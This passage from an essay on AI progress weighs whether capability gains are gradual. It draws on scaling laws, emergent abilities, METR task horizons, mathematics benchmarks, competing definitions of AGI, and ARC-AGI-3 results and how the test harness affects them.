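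AlphaZero may have been a jump in generality, measured by something like the number of games that one method can learn to play at a championship level. AI Impacts considers this argument but says it is unclear whether anyone had been trying to improve on that metric before. Without earlier values there is no trend, so the jump can't be expressed in years of earlier progress. The long records that make games useful all measure strength at one game. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into small games it has never seen, come closer to measuring generality, but their records are much shorter.

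## What language and image models show

Language models can do a much wider range of things than the single skill a chess rating measures. Their developers can track much of their progress with one number, the error a model makes when it predicts text.

### Learning by predicting text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token more likely next time. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. A model that can do some physics will predict the next line of a worked physics problem better than one that can't, so training tends to teach models facts and some reasoning along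 with grammar.

The prediction error, or loss, is an average over many tokens:

> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that really came next)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The "log-perplexity" figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are losses of this kind. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, while a loss of 0.76 means 47%. This small difference multiplies from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 typically gives the correct text about ten billion times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does.

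Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version of this scaling law in 2022:

> L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

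Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model ten times as large with ten times as much data would need about a hundred times the computing power, and its loss would be about 1.81. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore removes only about half of the avoidable error. (These losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which come from different text.)

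The curve has no jumps, and it predicts the loss of new models well. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes accurately forecasting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. However, predicting a model's loss is different from predicting what it will be able to do.

Developers have also learned to get more from the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they had made it about 44 times as efficient in six years, a little less than a doubling each year. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent.

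This looks like the accumulation of many small improvements that Hanson described, but it may understate the role of design. Patel and Han point out that much design work has made larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's early models used much the same basic design at increasing scale. The last column gives METR's estimate of each model's time horizon.

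| Model | Release | Parameters | New ability, according to OpenAI | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Coherent paragraphs | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 175 billion | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | not published | Fluent conversation | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 4 minutes |

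OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It sold access to GPT-3 through a programming interface, at first only to developers it approved. People who worked in AI paid close attention to both models, but most of the public did not.

In early 2022 OpenAI began to offer models that it had further trained to follow instructions, using human ratings. Developers could use GPT-3.5 from March. On 30 November the company released ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation, free on the web. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

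The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a huge surprise, but there was no comparable jump in the technology. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what the company already had, and that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. OpenAI had tuned the model to make it easier to talk to, and put it on a web page where anyone could try it. By then the company also had a considerably better model that the public didn't know about, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022.

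GPT-4 then seemed to make a jump of its own. OpenAI reported that it scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. The raw scores were 298 and 213 out of 400, a gain of 40%. Most human candidates score within a fairly narrow range, so a model that improves by 40% can pass nearly all of them at once. (Later analysis put GPT-4's percentile lower.)

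### Image generators

Image generation followed a similar course. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to a photograph in small steps until only noise is left, and teach a network to undo each step. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it little by little until a new picture appears.

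A common measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On one standard test, adversarial networks cut the best distance from 18.6 to 7.4 within a few months in 2018. A diffusion model reached 2.97 in 2021, but this improvement, by about the same factor, took almost three years.

Most people noticed image generators only in 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out. By this measure, the fastest progress had come four years earlier. But the measure doesn't account for how well a picture matches a written description, which is what made the 2022 programs useful to people who weren't researchers.

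### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even when loss falls smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

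Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
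|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model improves a great deal between 0.50 and 0.70, but its score hardly moves. The score then rises from 0.11 to 0.60 between 0.80 and 0.95.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model gave the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, it improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions also showed that the smaller models' exact-match scores were low rather than zero. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

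Wei answered that exact match is often what people care about. A bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct. In such cases, usefulness does jump even though the underlying skill improved gradually, and the jump is sharper for longer tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a model with 99% accuracy per step almost never succeeds. At 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%.

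Later work found some jumps that the scoring doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, including school mathematics, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. The threshold remained when the researchers used smoother scores.

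Some of these thresholds can be predicted in advance. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than usual. By measuring how far this training shifted the threshold, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. That is a modest range, since successive models have sometimes differed in computing power by a factor of a hundred.

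Abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. In an effect called grokking, a small network first memorises its examples and only much later, quite quickly, starts to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned a form of addition this way and found that the mechanism had formed gradually before the test score improved. Grokking concerns how one system learns, so it has little bearing on whether the field's best systems improve suddenly.

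Of the surprises that remain, OpenAI's sudden run of mathematical results matters most for forecasting. Developers can predict their next model's loss, but they can't yet predict which abilities the model will have.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. When METR introduced it in March 2025, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newest models, so, according to Second Thoughts, METR combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 small steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems that experts can spend eight hours on.

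METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It now gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

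METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success is therefore not 50% on every two-hour task.

The first estimate was that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. Growth in Epoch AI's own capability index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

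By May 2026 the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that METR warned against relying on any horizon estimate above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

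Astra was about as good on this measure as someone extending the trend in February would have expected, despite Brockman's talk of an AGI era. Its result of about 40 hours in September was 1.7 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, or one doubling every four months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Critics mostly dispute what the horizon means. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks are all in software, and that some of the gain may come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success, a figure later corrected, but only about one hour at 80%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, a stricter bar delays each milestone without changing the shape of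 the curve.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and models did poorly at it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. The models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

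Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is messier than METR's tasks and that models manage much shorter pieces of it. The length of task that models could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's trend is good evidence of steady, very fast progress on tasks that a computer can mark, but much weaker evidence about other work.

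### Is a sevenfold acceleration gradual?

According to a fit by Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast as before in February 2026. Scaling laws suggest the decline should have slowed instead, since each further gain takes more computing power than the last.

Part of the drop could come from the measurement. OpenAI used a fairly small sample of its own code, and Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. OpenAI's older models may also have divided text into tokens differently, which would affect the early points. Neither problem clearly explains a steep fall among the newest models. Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on OpenAI's sample and got 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company is not far behind.

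AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the size of the change. In the nine months to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.117 at the newer rate of 0.156 a year. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by 0.017. The difference of 0.1 equals about four and a half years of progress at the older rate, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires. It also built up over several models rather than one.

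The loss is also falling only about twice as fast in 2026 as in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when it fell by 0.08. This fits gw's explanation that much of the recent drop is delayed progress. gw cites Brockman, who described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

Other measures of progress didn't speed up sevenfold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had kept improving through reinforcement learning while their loss barely changed. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. METR's time horizon was still doubling in November 2026 at about the same pace as in 2024 and 2025.

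The acceleration is therefore compatible with gradualism, which requires many modest steps but not a particular pace. Still, it undercuts much of the comfort people take from gradualism. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. Anyone who had planned safety work around the trend of 2022 to 2025 would have lost most of their time without any single model making a large jump.

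Whether models keep improving at this pace depends partly on the cause. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and spending on computing, and gives automation a smaller part, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on some tasks as in earlier years, and that AI's help with research might explain about 80% of the speedup. nostalgebraist doubts this explanation because OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when AI could not yet have helped much. Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. That would be a one-time speedup, whereas one that comes from AI doing research could continue.

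### Mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case for gradualism, because AI went from poor to excellent at it in a few years and forecasters repeatedly expected slower progress. In 2021 the best language model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. That year, forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, expected the best score to reach 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

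FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones.

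Percentages make progress look faster than it is in the middle of such a climb, as match results did in chess. Odds measure it more fairly. A model that solves 5% of problems has odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.05.

| Date | Best score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 0.05 |
| January 2026 | 31% | 0.45 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 |

The odds grew about 1.4-fold a month in the first period and 1.8-fold a month in the second. Progress sped up, but far less than it appears to from the percentages. If the odds had grown at a constant rate throughout, the score would still have risen from 26% to 86% within six months. These figures are approximate because the test was revised, and three data points are too few to rule out a jump between them.

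Results on open problems change even more sharply. A proof with one serious gap proves nothing, so a model that is slowly getting better at long arguments may solve no famous problems for years and then several within weeks. That probably explains part of the run of results in 2026 that included the Navier–Stokes proof. The run is still just as important, because mathematicians had little time to prepare for it. Gradual improvement in the models would have helped them prepare only if somebody had known at what point the proofs would start.

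OpenAI thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

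The analogy between mathematics and AI research is plausible but incomplete. A computer can check a proof in Lean for very little money, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Testing an idea for training a better model requires an experiment, and ideas that work in small experiments sometimes fail at full scale. OpenAI concedes that AI research relies more on experiments, but says the field has often overlooked simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, models that are good at finding them could make a lot of progress before experiments became the bottleneck. METR's results on judgment are a reason to expect AI research to progress more slowly than mathematics did.

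### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions differed, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano recorded their forecasts about whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the normal time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. They bet what he called one bit of epistemic credit, not money.

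At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold, within the time limits, and Yudkowsky won his bet.

Christiano's second forecast, which concerned the hardest problem, held up. He had defined the hardest problem as the sixth, with exceptions for certain combinations of subjects. DeepMind's systems solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under his exceptions the third was the hardest that year, and the systems failed to solve it. Both models of 2025 failed on the sixth.

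The result does indeed provide one bit of evidence, because Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, since both men had thought failure more likely.

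The result is stronger evidence of fast progress than of a sudden jump. Christiano's forecast was too low, as the MATH forecasts had been, and people who expect smooth progress can easily underestimate how fast it will be. But AI had first won a silver medal, one point short of gold, and two companies then reached gold in the same week with the same score. This roughly fits Christiano's general theory, which predicts that a slightly worse version comes first and that several groups compete.

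Still, he had written in advance that a loss, meaning a gold medal by 2025, might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people put into a problem than on gradual scaling. Developers did put great effort into mathematics, and the results came quickly. By his reasoning, other subjects that AI developers have so far neglected are worth watching, since a concentrated effort there could bring similarly fast gains.

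## What counts as general intelligence, and how the answer moves the date

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their bet because the Olympiad has a cutoff score for gold, but AGI has no agreed cutoff. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that three OpenAI executives gave different answers, within about ten days of each other, on how close the company was to AGI. Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Greg Brockman thought AGI had arrived.

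The term "artificial general intelligence" began as a label for an ambition, with no test for whether a machine had achieved it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general intelligence. People were by then using "artificial intelligence" to describe programs such as spam filters, so Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding the word "general".

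### Success everywhere, or speed of learning

Legg also helped to write the most mathematical definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent. An environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

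Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earned 0.6 in all three would score 0.094, while one that earned 1 in the simplest and nothing in the others would score 0.125. The specialist scores higher because the simplest environment has most of the total weight. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, which makes such a narrow agent less competitive, but the weights still strongly affect the score.

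No program can compute K in general. K also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this makes the whole ranking subjective, since a suitable choice of language can make an agent look nearly perfect or nearly useless. The formula can't give a date for AGI either, because it has no threshold for human-level intelligence, only a quantity that can rise forever.

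François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can produce skill at any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two players reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the faster learner is more intelligent. AlphaZero does badly by this standard because it played 44 million practice games.

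It is hard to decide what counts as experience. A language model may pick up a new game in fewer moves than a person, but only after training on a large share of the internet. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. But people have a head start too, because a billion years of evolution gave them brains that already expect objects, space and other minds. Nobody has an agreed way to compare that head start with the trillions of words a model is trained on.

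### Doing most of the work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard divides this into two requirements, that the system can do many kinds of work and that it can do so without a person directing every step. This definition is the closest to what most people worry about, which is their jobs.

But the list of valuable work changes as machines take over tasks. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work, and people do other things. A definition that always refers to current work might therefore never be met, however much machines do. Fixing the list in advance would solve this. Tom Davidson did so by weighting tasks by their value in 2020. The definition would also need to specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether manual work counts.

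The results OpenAI published for Astra don't show that it does a job better than the person now paid to do it. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows with many steps. GDPval comes closer to comparing a model with paid workers, but OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra as of the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026).

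### A profile of abilities

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately on how many things they can do and how well they do them, so a narrow system and a general one can have the same performance level.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | about as good as an unskilled person | early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
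| Competent | better than half of skilled adults | voice assistants | none |
| Expert | better than 90% | grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | better than 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none |

The word "skilled" means that a translation program is compared with people who know both languages, rather than with people in general, most of whom would score zero. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?* on the grounds that employers don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people. He adds that even the paper's 2025 update rates AI as "emerging" rather than "competent".

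A scheme of this kind improves on a single date by giving several. Its weakness is that Morris and colleagues left the tests for later. They wanted a general system to reach a level on most cognitive tasks but didn't list the tasks, so two people can place the same model on different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it lists the tasks used to measure this. The tasks are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on intelligence tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper tests ten of these abilities with questions adapted from human tests, and each ability is worth ten points.

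| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The columns add up to the published totals. But *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a follow-up on how to combine the ten scores, gives 58% for GPT-5, which is either a mistake or a figure from an earlier draft.

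Some of the scores look odd. GPT-5 writes far faster than anyone can type, but it gets only three points for speed because several of the speed tests involve images, sounds or a mouse. In one, the test-taker has to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace the total would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero out of ten for storing memories, and on that trend the score would stay at zero. The method of combining the scores matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole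 profile of scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The website where they present their definition shows no model newer than GPT-5, so readers can't tell from it how far Astra has come.

In March 2026 DeepMind published its own list of ten abilities, again with Legg as a co-author. The list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), but has no separate entries for mathematics or speed. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities it considered hardest to measure. According to Huxiu, DeepMind judged that leading models were ahead of most people in mathematics and factual memory but behind them at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. Both expert groups listed ten abilities, but their lists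 differ, which suggests that any single percentage depends heavily on who drew up the list.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from other milestones that could come before or after it. "Recursive AI" could carry out the entire process of AI research without people. "Replacement AI" could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A machine could be recursive AI but fall short of AGI because, for example, it couldn't remember a film it watched the day before.

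### Chess and the AI effect

Chess once seemed the obvious test of machine intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes the leading AI researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 called chess the supreme intellectual game. They thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry.

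Deep Blue could only play chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. After it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it didn't.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Many people in AI find this unfair, because no machine can ever meet a standard that rises with every success. Something similar happened with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but hardly anyone took that as the arrival of AGI.

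The other reading is that chess was a poor test, and that people learned this only when a machine passed it. A person who plays chess well can usually also plan, concentrate and learn other difficult subjects, so Newell, Shaw and Simon reasonably took skill at chess as a sign of those other abilities. Deep Blue played chess well without having them, which showed that chess skill is not a reliable sign of them in machines.

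Either reading can be right, depending on whether the machine also has the abilities that the test was supposed to indicate. Deep Blue lacked them, so Hofstadter was right to change his mind. A language model that passes a bar exam is a harder case, because it can also summarise a contract and explain a statute, though early models invented court cases. The more of these abilities a machine has, the more a new objection looks like an excuse.

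Companies can move the standard in the opposite direction. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading laboratories now try to erase it.

### A test that fell within months

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid the problem with chess by giving each solver puzzles it can't have practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no rules, instructions or stated goal. According to ARC Prize (2026), the player has to explore, work out how the game works and what counts as winning, and then use what it has learned on harder levels.

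People could solve every game, but AI models did very poorly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four models tested, and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how two slightly later models went wrong. Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a false theory. GPT-5.5 generated better ideas but didn't stick to them. In one game built on reflections, it identified the mirror effect, then switched to theories about Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

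The scoring exaggerates both failure and success. On each level, a solver gets

> (moves a human needed ÷ moves the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs ten times as many moves as the human gets 1%, not 10%. Suppose successive models need four times as many moves as the human, then twice as many, then the same number. The number of moves halves each time, but the scores go from 6% to 25% to 100%. As with the ten-token answers in the previous section, steady improvement produces a sudden jump in the score.

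The Decoder reports that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize now describes it as the median of those who finished the level. "Humans score 100%" means that people solved all the games, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

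By September, AI systems had nearly solved the test. The table's figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
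| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's results list doesn't name the harness, so the columns for Opus 5's score and for Fable 5.2's 97.7% are inferences from the dates and the other figures.)

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison most people saw, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor, mixes the two columns. In the standard column alone, the best score rose from 0.4% to 30%, then 63%, then 81% over eight months, and models from three companies held the lead. Progress was extremely fast, but it didn't come from a single leap by one model.

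Part of the change does seem to have been abrupt, and ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote itself notes in a compressed algebraic shorthand that recorded where objects were and what to do next.

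Astra was less efficient with money. Its run at 99.9% cost $18,817 and must have covered fewer than all 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Testing a model or a whole system

The two columns differ because of memory. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

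ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, while the provider's harness preserves the reasoning itself. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. However, The Decoder describes a dispute over whether that comparison ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. The provider's harness tests the combination of model and harness that customers use. The ranking also depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard one but loses when providers' harnesses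 are used.

Some harnesses do give unfair help. Researchers hand-built one for Opus 4.6 that scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on a game they didn't, so the intelligence came mostly from the people who wrote it. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different, because it works for any game and contains no hints. People can remember their last move, and it's hard to see why a machine shouldn't be allowed to. The 99.9% figure therefore seems a fairer measure of whether a *system* can learn unfamiliar games. Franzen reports a case in between. Nvidia announced in August that its agent software had scored 100% on all 25 public games, which anyone can study beforehand.

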